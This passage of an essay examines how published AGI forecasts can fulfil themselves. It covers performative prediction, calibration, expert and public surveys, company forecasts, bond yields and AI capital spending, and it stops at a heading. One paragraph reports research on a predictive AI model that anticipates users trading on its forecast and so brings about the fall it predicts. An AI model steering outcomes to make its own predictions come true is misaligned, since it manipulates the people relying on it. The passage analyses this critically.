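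Aubert's appeal to experience is weaker. Some past election predictions succeeded, which shows that a correct public prediction is sometimes possible, but nobody on Simon's side denied that. A forecaster can't tell from those successes whether one is possible in her own case.

In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) asked, as Grunberg and Modigliani had, whether a public prediction can be correct when people believe it, but he used a model of a whole economy in which people trade many goods under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct prediction could fail to exist even when the economy was otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster used only a very narrow class of data. This doesn't contradict Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 theorem, but it is a reason not to extend that theorem from one price to an economy. A forecast that draws on chip orders, share prices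 and the progress of AI models at once is closer to Jordan's setting than to the market for a single good such as wheat.

A forecaster facing the restriction can still be right on average by randomising. She tosses a coin before each forecast and publishes 0.499 on heads and 0.5 on tails. The chance of the event is 0.7 after heads and 0.3 after tails, which averages 0.5, almost exactly what she publishes. Perdomo shows that where the chance of the event jumps in response to the forecast, a forecaster may have to randomise in this way to match outcomes at all. Similarly, in game theory, Holmes should choose his station at random.

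The forecaster is accurate only on average. The event follows 70% of her 0.499 forecasts and 30% of her 0.5 forecasts, so each forecast is about 20 points wrong. The errors cancel only because she makes them in both directions. If she forecasts only one event, she gains nothing, because there is no opposite error to cancel hers.

### When several forecasts are correct

Where investors copy one another, f rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again, and it crosses the diagonal three times. If the published chance is 0.113, most investors stay away, and the chance is indeed 0.113. If it is 0.887, they pile in and make that number correct. A forecast of 0.5 is also correct, but only if the forecaster hits it exactly. From 0.55 her revisions run 0.579, 0.624, 0.686 and on up to 0.887, and from 0.45 they run 0.421, 0.376, 0.314 and on down to 0.113. (A shift in f can also make one of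 these fixed points vanish, and confidence may then collapse.)

The theorem guarantees at least one crossing but does not rule out others. Economists encountered this problem after John Muth proposed in 1961 that the forecasts of people in a market do not differ systematically from those of economic theory, which amounts to assuming that everyone has found the fixed point. According to *The Origin and the Resolution of Nonuniqueness in Linear Rational Expectations* (2018), as soon as economists applied the idea to models in which people forecast far ahead, they found that it did not pick out one set of expectations. By the 1980s they were studying "sunspot" equilibria, in which an economy responds to an irrelevant signal because everybody expects it to. Muth had built on the 1954 proofs, yet Modigliani and Simon both took a poor view of his theory, according to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical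 Finance*.

Palacio-Vera explains the extra solutions by dividing people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. He finds that with a significant share of hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe her. This requires that people learn from their forecasting errors, a condition Grunberg and Modigliani had not included.

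If everybody is a tracker and believes the forecaster completely, she can make a correct public prediction even where no correct private one is possible. In Merton's bank example, nobody could have predicted the failure by studying the accounts in private, but a fully trusted announcement that the bank would fail by Thursday would have come true. The forecaster's credibility, rather than her knowledge of banking, limits what she can correctly predict.

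For a forecaster of AI, several fixed points are in some ways worse than none. She can't choose between 0.113 and 0.887 by accuracy, since each would be accurate if she published it, and by picking one she helps decide whether the investment happens. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises this problem for AI systems that people use as forecasters. In its example, a model that predicts share prices takes into account that its users will trade on the prediction, so it can forecast a fall that then happens because they sell. The paper argues that we can't rely on users refusing to act on a forecast of something terrible, because this only favours futures that look good to whoever reads the forecast, and people may bring about even a bad-looking future if each of them gains by acting on it. Selling first in a falling market is an example.

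### Performative prediction

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought the problem into machine learning under the name performative prediction. Standard machine learning assumes that a model's predictions don't change the data. Perdomo and his colleagues replaced that assumption with a distribution map, which assigns to each model the distribution of data that results from deploying it. The response function f(p) is about the simplest possible distribution map, with one event and a "model" that is a single number.

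*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends a small country road as the fastest way home from a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road. So many drivers follow the advice that the country road jams. Another example is a bank whose credit scores help cause the defaults they predict, as with King and Mertens's lender. Borrowers who learn about the scoring may also change their payment patterns to improve their scores. The distribution map covers both effects, although the score changes whether borrowers default in the first and the evidence about them in the second.

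A model is performatively stable if no other model would have done better on the data that appeared after it was deployed, so a stable model is the counterpart of a fixed point. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that its own deployment would produce. A stable forecast can fail to be optimal even in the simple investment example. Suppose we measure error as the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if AI automates coding by the date and 0 if it doesn't. When f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the expected error is 0.2 + 0.1p. The correct forecast, 0.40, has an expected error of 0.24. The optimal forecast is 0, with an expected error of 0.20, although the chance of the event is then 20%.

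A forecast of 0 does better because it discourages investors, which makes the event less likely and its absence easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, and distinguish it from learning, which means fitting existing data. They connect steering to power, because a large platform can lower its error by pushing its users towards more predictable behaviour. A scoring rule that rewarded low squared error would give our forecaster an incentive to steer too.

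Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a developer can check stability by testing whether the current model is the best fit to the data it produces. To confirm that the model is optimal, she would have to know what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which nothing that people hear challenges their beliefs. An industry whose forecasts keep coming true may be in that position, with no sign in its own data that a different forecast would have led to a different outcome.

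**When retraining converges.** Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining the model, which corresponds to the revisions in the table. The 2020 paper proved that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, γ measures how sharply the error function curves upwards around its lowest point, and β measures how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of that function. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

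When the forecast is a single number and the loss is half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, so the condition is that a one-point change in the forecast changes the chance by less than one point. In the opposition example the chance changes by half a point, so the error halves every round, as in the table. When f(p) = 1 − p it changes by exactly one point, so the condition fails and the revisions cycle. When investors copy one another, the chance changes by 1.6 points per point of forecast around 0.5, so the theorem does not apply, and there are in fact three stable forecasts.

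One difference Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list between this framework and the older economics is that machine learning makes many predictions about individuals, each of which changes that individual's outcome, while in economics one central forecast about the whole economy moves it. A timeline for AGI is a central forecast, so it is closer to Simon's election example than to the bank's credit scores.

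### Calibration without knowing the response

Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct forecast exists but gave no practical way to find it. Perdomo's 2025 paper provides a method that works for any response function, even one with jumps. The forecasts should be calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time. Perdomo also requires forecasts to match outcomes within each of a chosen list of groups, such as students from one school or cases that received a high forecast.

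His method starts from a game of many rounds. In each round the forecaster commits to a rule for turning the facts of a case into a forecast, then sees the outcome, which may depend on her forecast in any way. One algorithm he uses, which Vovk and colleagues developed in 2005, considers each possible forecast and adds up her past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases and forecasts. It then looks for a forecast at which the errors cancel out, which doesn't require her to know f. If she has been too low around every possible forecast, she forecasts 1, and if too high, 0. At the end she keeps the rules from every round and picks one at random for each new case.

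Perdomo proves that the resulting forecasts come close to calibration, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. For the simplest test, which checks only whether forecasts match outcomes on average, his formula puts the error below about 0.08 after 10,000 rounds, with 95% confidence. After 100 rounds the bound is 0.79, which is nearly useless for a number between 0 and 1. These are worst-case limits, and the actual error may be much smaller.

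The same paper shows that calibrated forecasts can be useless. Perdomo constructs a case in which the true chance of an event is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. No fixed forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster who randomly switches between 50% and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated. She always says about 50%, the event happens about half the time, and her forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Her expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this case. If she had forecast 0%, the chance would have been 1% and her expected squared error 0.01, and forecasting 100% would have done equally well. An observer could not tell this from her record, because the outcomes would match her forecasts, and might conclude that she had no influence on them.

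To choose well between such forecasts, she would need to know f. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, studied when past data can reveal it. In general they can't, even if every prediction was recorded. If a lender's model always gives the same score to people with the same finances, nobody can separate the effect of the score from the effect of the finances. Adding some randomness to the scores makes this possible, because similar borrowers then get different scores. Coarse scores can also help, because two nearly identical borrowers may fall on opposite sides of a boundary. AI forecasts rarely provide either kind of variation, since most forecasters watch the same trends and change their forecasts when the trends change.

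### Why AGI does not fit

Perdomo's guarantee requires many cases drawn independently from one unchanging population. Each outcome may depend only on the facts of the case and the published forecast, and the forecaster must see the results as she goes along. School graduation comes reasonably close to meeting these conditions, since thousands of students finish every year. AGI, however, arrives at most once. By the time a forecast of "AGI by 2030" proves right or wrong, investors will have made the decisions it influenced, and there will be no second case on which to correct it.

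People also have to respond to the same forecast in the same way each time. In the basic form of performative prediction, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge, the same model always produces the same data, regardless of earlier rounds. Responses to AGI forecasts change over time. Investors who have already paid for data centres will not react to a 40% forecast as they did before, and somebody who has seen five earlier forecasts fail may ignore the sixth.

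The 1954 argument doesn't depend on repetition, so it still applies to a forecast of AGI. If the response to the forecast is smooth, some probability will be correct once published. But nobody could confirm that a forecaster had found it. If she publishes 40% and AGI arrives by the forecast date, the true chance may have been 40% or 90%, and a single arrival isn't enough to tell which.

Forecasters can get more rounds by asking smaller questions, such as whether a given company's next model will pass a given test. A forecaster who published one such forecast a week for ten years, and learned each answer before publishing the next forecast, would have 520 rounds. Even if her audience never changed, Perdomo's formula would guarantee only that her average error was below about 0.35.

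## How developers, investors and the public form expectations of AI progress

The response functions in the previous section take an audience's reaction to a forecast as given, but that reaction depends on what people already expect and how they came to expect it. An engineer who has tested the latest models may ignore a company head who predicts AGI by 2030, while an investor with no prior view may adopt that date.

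### Deep uncertainty and the beauty contest

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. An insurer with records of thousands of house fires faces risk, but someone deciding whether to build a data centre for AGI faces uncertainty, because there are no past cases of AGI from which to calculate the probabilities.

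AI forecasters face deep uncertainty, meaning that they disagree about both how to model AI progress and what probabilities to assign. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to different definitions of AGI, but also observe that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data. People in this position look for other guides, including one another's opinions.

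In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A sensible competitor ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects others to pick, knowing that they are doing the same. Similarly, an investor who thinks AGI is fifty years away may still buy shares in an AI company because she expects other buyers to be more excited next year.

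### Extrapolating a trend

Many dated forecasts of AI start from METR's chart of time horizons. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander starts from the chart and arrives at a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks current models are already clever enough in one sense, but get confused, make things up and are poor at acting on their own. METR's chart suggests that they are improving exponentially at long tasks, which would bring them to human level near the early end of his range. He widens the range because AI that speeds up AI research could bring AGI sooner, though he thinks nobody knows by how much, and because a shortage of compute around 2028 or a limit nobody has noticed could delay it.

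Alexander forecasts the use of AI separately from its capabilities. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. A reader who takes "AGI by 2034" to mean that AI will replace office workers that year has misread him.

*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research around October 2025, starts from the same chart but is more cautious. The trend at the time implied that by the end of 2026 models would complete 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. The author halves METR's horizons to estimate how models do on real engineering work inside an AI company, though he says this factor is a guess. He also expects the last few skills to be slow to automate, and thinks one to four years might pass between automating engineering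 and AI that can do almost any intellectual work. He estimates that even if AI made engineers ten times faster, AI progress would speed up by only about 70%, because it also depends on compute and other kinds of work.

Each forecast therefore depends partly on the chart and partly on adjustments that forecasters can't yet settle with data. The Redwood author concedes one good objection to his method. Models could barely do software engineering on their own until about 18 months before he wrote, so the long trend he extends comes mostly from models too weak to be a fair guide.

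On 8 May 2026 METR listed an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The extrapolation had not predicted that level until the end of the year. At the time, the institute was conducting one of its regular surveys of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. The median expert expected the best model of 2026 to reach 3.4 hours by December.

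### What surveys of experts measure

The 2047 and 2116 dates from the 2023 survey of AI researchers are the years in which the respondents' average probability reached 50%. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The resulting year may be far from any respondent's own estimate. If one respondent were certain of 2030 and another certain of 2100, the average would be exactly 50% for the seventy years between.

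The two dates are also forecasts of nearly the same thing. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers were so far apart, but they point out two differences in how the questions were presented. Only the researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations were first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to name a job that machines would take over last. Thinking of the hardest job may make full automation seem further away.

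A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents when the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half what the chance would be after a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For machines that could do every task, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. A third method, based on researchers' estimates of how much of the distance to human level their own field had already covered, implied 19 years.

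For this reason, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* from AI Impacts, which runs these surveys, recommends quoting a range. Its reanalysis combined both versions of the question and found that researchers gave a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Newspapers usually prefer a single year, and an investor who reads only "2047" won't know that the other version of the question gave 2116.

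AI Impacts published its next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The 50% date was 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, so the gap between the two wordings narrowed from 69 years to 56. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 addresses, and about 10% responded. It suspects that the survey under-represents researchers at the leading companies, which publish less and less at the conferences where it found its names. It collected the answers in December 2024, so they were already 21 months old when the survey was published.

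In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI differently, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked experts how likely it was that more than half of its panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, in what year. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050.

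| Who answered | When | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2116 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI on the institute's definition, assuming the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | 2050 |
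| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |

The assumption behind the 2050 date matters. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the panel ever agrees gives only about a 40% chance by 2050. The chance reaches 50% when the assumed-arrival figure reaches 62.5%, and since the experts put that figure at 75% by 2065, the unconditional date falls in the late 2050s. (This is a rough calculation, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same people.)

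The website Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% said that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews had defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a much lower bar than the institute's. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about researchers in general, but a headline from either survey could mislead someone who had read only the other.

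The institute can settle a question that has no objective answer by asking what the panel will agree on, but forecasters must then predict one another's choices, like Keynes's competitors. In 2025 it described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best description of 2030. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid". At first the institute presented such answers as the probability of each scenario. But if every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average would still be 23%, even though they would all be certain that most of the panel would choose something slower. According to a comment under its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the institute restored the original wording after critics objected.

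### Company forecasts as evidence and as sales talk

Employees of AI companies work with models before the public sees them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI would bring explosive growth. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use, so outsiders may know even less about these systems in future.

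Insiders might be more confident because they have seen better evidence. They might also have joined an AI company because they already expected rapid progress, and their pay may now depend on that progress. Interviews can't separate these explanations.

Company heads have further reasons to sound confident, since predicting a near date helps them raise money, recruit staff and get governments' attention. Anthropic has published the most definite forecast. In March 2025, when it announced its recommendations to the White House for an AI action plan, it said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described a system that could also work on its own for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

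Redwood Research found that the strength of the forecast varied between documents. Amodei's original essay said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Anthropic's formal submission said it could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and its announcement changed "could" to "we expect". A reader could reasonably have inferred a one-in-four chance from the essay and a better-than-even chance from the announcement. Redwood's author knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark who expected powerful AI so soon. Many of their colleagues could see the same models, so private knowledge is a weak explanation for their short timelines.

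To make the forecast testable, Redwood's author proposed that powerful AI should be able to automate virtually all AI research and development, most remote scientific research and most white-collar work that people can do remotely. He would count the forecast as false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

He also worked out what Anthropic should expect along the way. By June 2026, AI would succeed at most engineering tasks that take an employee two weeks. By September, it would succeed at most tasks that take many months, and make research engineers about five times as productive. By December, it would do virtually all research engineering. Redwood reconstructed these milestones because Anthropic had published hardly any of its own.

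Anthropic's later figures put it behind this schedule. In *When AI builds itself*, a post from June 2026, it said that if the trend held, AI could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks. In September it reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and humans still supervised the work. The increase was very fast, but full automation by early 2027 would require even faster progress. Powerful AI therefore looks unlikely to arrive on Anthropic's schedule, though the deadline has not passed.

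An earlier forecast by Amodei gives some idea of the size of the error. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In October, Redwood's author judged that this hadn't happened. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, 14 months after the forecast. The share of code AI writes is also a poor measure of its usefulness. In 2025 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them only 20–40% faster, although it was probably already writing most of the code they kept.

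Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various forecasts with AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. AI experts expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated it most. Todd suggests that expecting what company leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have worked well. He had forecast rapid progress and been accused of believing company hype, so he had a stake in the result, but he also judged his own forecasts too slow.

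His result is a reason to take company forecasts seriously, while allowing for some delay. But even company heads with good records aren't independent observers, because unlike superforecasters they can spend money to make their predictions come true. OpenAI has described its March 2028 date for an automated AI researcher as an internal goal. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that OpenAI plans around such dates and might be quite wrong about them.

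### What investors' prices reveal

Share prices reflect some of investors' expectations about AI, but different beliefs can lead to the same price. Suppose an AI company would be worth $100 billion if AI proved to be an ordinary technology and $1 trillion if the company built AGI. An investor who gave AGI a 10% chance would value the company at 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000, or $190 billion. The possibility of AGI nearly doubles the valuation, even though the investor thinks AGI is unlikely. Someone who expected no AGI but excellent sales of office software could pay the same price, as could someone who hoped to resell the shares to a more optimistic buyer. Share prices also reveal little about fear of extinction, because no investor would survive to profit from predicting it.

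Interest rates should be more informative, since AGI would affect the whole economy. In a standard economic model, the real interest rate is roughly

r = ρ + γg

where ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow now and have less reason to save, so lenders can charge more. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 11%. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that investors were not expecting transformative AI soon. They added that fear of extinction would also raise rates, because people who expect to die have little reason to save.

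In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how US bond yields, the returns that bonds pay at their current prices, moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, yields fell, most of all on long-term bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. Yields fell on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected ones and corporate bonds. In their model, the fall means that investors expected slower consumption growth, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or a world of plenty less likely, or both. They found no sign that greater uncertainty about growth explained the fall.

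The releases took place within two years, and central bank decisions and inflation figures also moved yields in those weeks, so it is hard to be sure that AI caused the changes. Investors usually know that a new model is coming, so yields can respond only to the difference between the model and what investors expected. A fall in yields after a release could mean that investors were disappointed with that model but still confident about AI in general. The interpretation also treats the bond market as one household choosing when to consume, although many buyers hold government bonds because regulations or their own policies require it. The study is better evidence that AI releases moved bond prices than of what bondholders believe about AGI.

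Investors might also expect capable AI without expecting rapid economic growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Ezra Karger and his colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 specialists in the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about three scenarios for 2030. Swedroe reports in the investment newsletter *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* that 61% of economists expected moderate or rapid progress, but the median forecast for annual economic growth was only 2.5%. Even assuming rapid progress, only the AI specialists expected growth above 4%, according to Klement in *How fast is AI going to develop?*. If bond investors share the economists' view, low interest rates don't show how good they expect AI models to become.

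### What the public expects

The public expects slower AI progress than experts do on most questions, and worse results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts on the institute's panel. Klement, however, found the public in Karger's survey more inclined than superforecasters to expect rapid progress.

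On the institute's panel, 42% of the public and 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, the figures were 17% and 56%. The expert figures are close, but the public figures differ by 25 points, so measured public optimism depends heavily on whom the pollster asks and how. In both surveys, the public was less optimistic than the experts. Pew also found that 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over twenty years, compared with 39% of experts.

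SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports the results of a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, conducted for Yahoo News in October 2025. Fifty-three per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

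Poll answers about AI are weaker evidence of what people will do than investments are, because investors lose money if they act on a wrong forecast and poll respondents risk nothing by saying that AI will probably destroy humanity. Somebody who tells YouGov that extinction is likely and uses a chatbot that afternoon may not be firmly convinced, or may reasonably think that giving up chatbots wouldn't reduce the danger. The answers could still matter if a politician or an accident gave people something specific to support.

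### Why different people end up with the same expectations

People who publish AGI forecasts often know one another and use the same material. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Ajeya Cotra commented on Redwood's post, which builds its schedule for Anthropic by compressing the one in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, as did Scott Alexander, who cites the same group's models as some of the best work on how far AI might speed up its own development. Sarma and colleagues also thank Kokotajlo and Cotra, along with critics of short timelines. These forecasters disagree about dates, but a mistake in METR's chart or in a widely used model would push many of their forecasts in the same direction.

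Readers who get forecasts second-hand may count one source as several. Klement and Swedroe write separate newsletters for investors, but on this question both were summarising Karger's survey. AI systems may add to the problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gave 241 language models a question from a survey of AI researchers, asking for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The models' median was 10%, and 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. Someone who asked five chatbots would get similar answers, but their agreement would be poor evidence that the answers were right.

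Stories also make people's expectations more alike. The sociologist Jens Beckert argued in *Imagined Futures* (2016) that investors and entrepreneurs act on "fictional expectations", meaning imagined rather than false ones. When people can't calculate the future, they imagine one in enough detail to act as if it were true, and a convincing version lets strangers coordinate. For example, an investor, a chip supplier and a software engineer can all commit to a data centre if each accepts a story in which demand for AI keeps growing.

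Conviction narrative theory, which the psychologists David Tuckett and Samuel Johnson developed with colleagues, describes how a person uses a story to make a decision. An investor, for example, looks for a narrative that explains what she has seen, such as that larger models have kept getting better. She uses it to imagine what will happen if she invests, and notices whether that future excites or frightens her. If her excitement outweighs her doubt, she has enough conviction to act, and she has to sustain it while the result remains unknown. People pick up these narratives from others, so a good story can spread the same conviction through an industry without people agreeing on a probability.

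*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies Beckert's idea to AGI. Ordinary hype promises something soon and tends to end in disappointment, whereas "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at a distant and indefinite time. This makes the promise almost impossible to check and lets it keep attracting money. Promoters can also revise a broad promise after a setback, while a narrow promise about a drug such as insulin fails. On this account, uncertainty sustains investment, and venture capitalists have reason to encourage it because they make their money from a few enormous successes.

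The paper is theoretical and rests on a selection of statements by AGI's promoters, so it can't show how much investment their story caused. Its argument also fits some forecasts badly. Anthropic gave a date and a list of abilities, which a critic was able to turn into a test with a 2027 deadline. But the critic had to supply the definitions and milestones himself, which supports the complaint that such forecasts are vague. It would be fair to judge company forecasts by how much of the test the company specified.

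It can be reasonable to adopt other people's expectations. Few people can evaluate an AI model, and no investor or voter has time to check every claim. Averaging the views of a group of specialists also partly cancels their individual errors. Todd's scores give some support for deferring to experts, whose forecasts were more accurate than the public's over the 18 months he studied.

The benefit depends on how independent the specialists are. Suppose each specialist's date for AGI has a typical error of 10 years, and the errors of any two have a correlation of c. The typical error of the average of n specialists is then

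10 × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)c)

If 25 specialists are each typically wrong by 10 years and their errors are unrelated, c is 0 and their average is typically wrong by 2 years. If they read the same charts and talk to the same people, so that c is 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about 7.2 years, slightly worse than the 7.1 or so for two independent specialists. Adding another thousand people from the same circle would barely help. It is still sensible to defer to the group, since its average is more accurate than a single specialist, but not to treat its agreement as strong confirmation.

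Deference also hides information. If an engineer privately doubts that her company will meet its date but says nothing because everyone around her seems sure, others may take her silence as agreement. If enough people copy earlier opinions in this way, they create an information cascade, in which new arrivals ignore what they know and follow the crowd. Deferring to the wrong group can also mislead people. The superforecasters in Todd's comparison had earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, and anyone who relied on it for AI would have expected much less progress than occurred.

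## How forecasts steer the money, chips and people that build AI

A forecast that AI will be valuable can help make it so by attracting investment. Investors who expect high returns provide capital, companies spend it on chips and electricity, and developers use those to train larger models. If the new models are better, forecasters raise their estimates and investors provide more capital. Any of these steps could fail, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

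### Why compute looked like a predictable purchase

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts the next word better. Loss fell smoothly as they used more compute, roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss and C is the compute used in training. Each doubling of compute therefore cuts the loss by about 3.4%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 11%. Researchers call regular gains of this kind scaling laws. A developer could train a few small, cheap models, draw a line through the results and read off the loss of a model a thousand times more expensive. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted the final loss of its model GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

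A drug company that doubles its research budget may get nothing for it, but an AI developer that doubled its compute knew fairly accurately what loss it would get, so its spending looked less like research and more like a purchase. Customers pay for useful work, though, and developers can't use the formula for predicting loss to work out how low the loss must go before a model can keep a company's accounts. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that some of GPT-4's abilities had remained hard to predict. To forecast returns, developers therefore also had to guess what a lower loss would be worth.

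### What companies spend, and why

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet (Google's owner) and Oracle spent $399 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to Mint's *Why the Nvidia-Groq deal is adding fuel to the debate*. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compared what four of them planned to spend in 2026 at three points in the year, in billions of dollars:

| Company | January | July | October |
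|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

In the third quarter, these four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Bank of America expects the largest data-centre operators to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

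Company heads often justify the spending by the risk of being late. In July 2024, Google's Sundar Pichai told investors that underinvesting was a far greater risk than overinvesting. On a podcast in September 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the company would be badly placed if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was possible in three years and Meta had built as though it would take five. He thought that was worse than wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars.

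This reasoning lets a forecast influence a budget even if the person setting it thinks the forecast is probably wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that building too late would cost a company ten times as much as building too early. The company should then build early whenever it gives the short timeline more than about a 9% chance. A forecast that raised the company's estimate from 5% to 15% would be enough to change its plans.

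By contrast, Microsoft's Satya Nadella warned in February 2025 that "there will be an overbuild" of AI capacity, but his company kept spending. He expected overbuilding to make capacity cheaper to lease, which would benefit Microsoft because it rents data centres as well as owning them.

These statements are the most direct evidence that expectations guide spending, but they come from people who have to defend large budgets to shareholders, and they don't show that any published forecast changed a decision. Venture capital, which funds young private companies, is also inconclusive evidence. AI firms received 61% of it worldwide in 2025, according to the OECD (2026), and deals of more than $100 million made up about 73% of the AI total. The investors must have expected large returns, though not necessarily from AGI.

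### Debt and commitments

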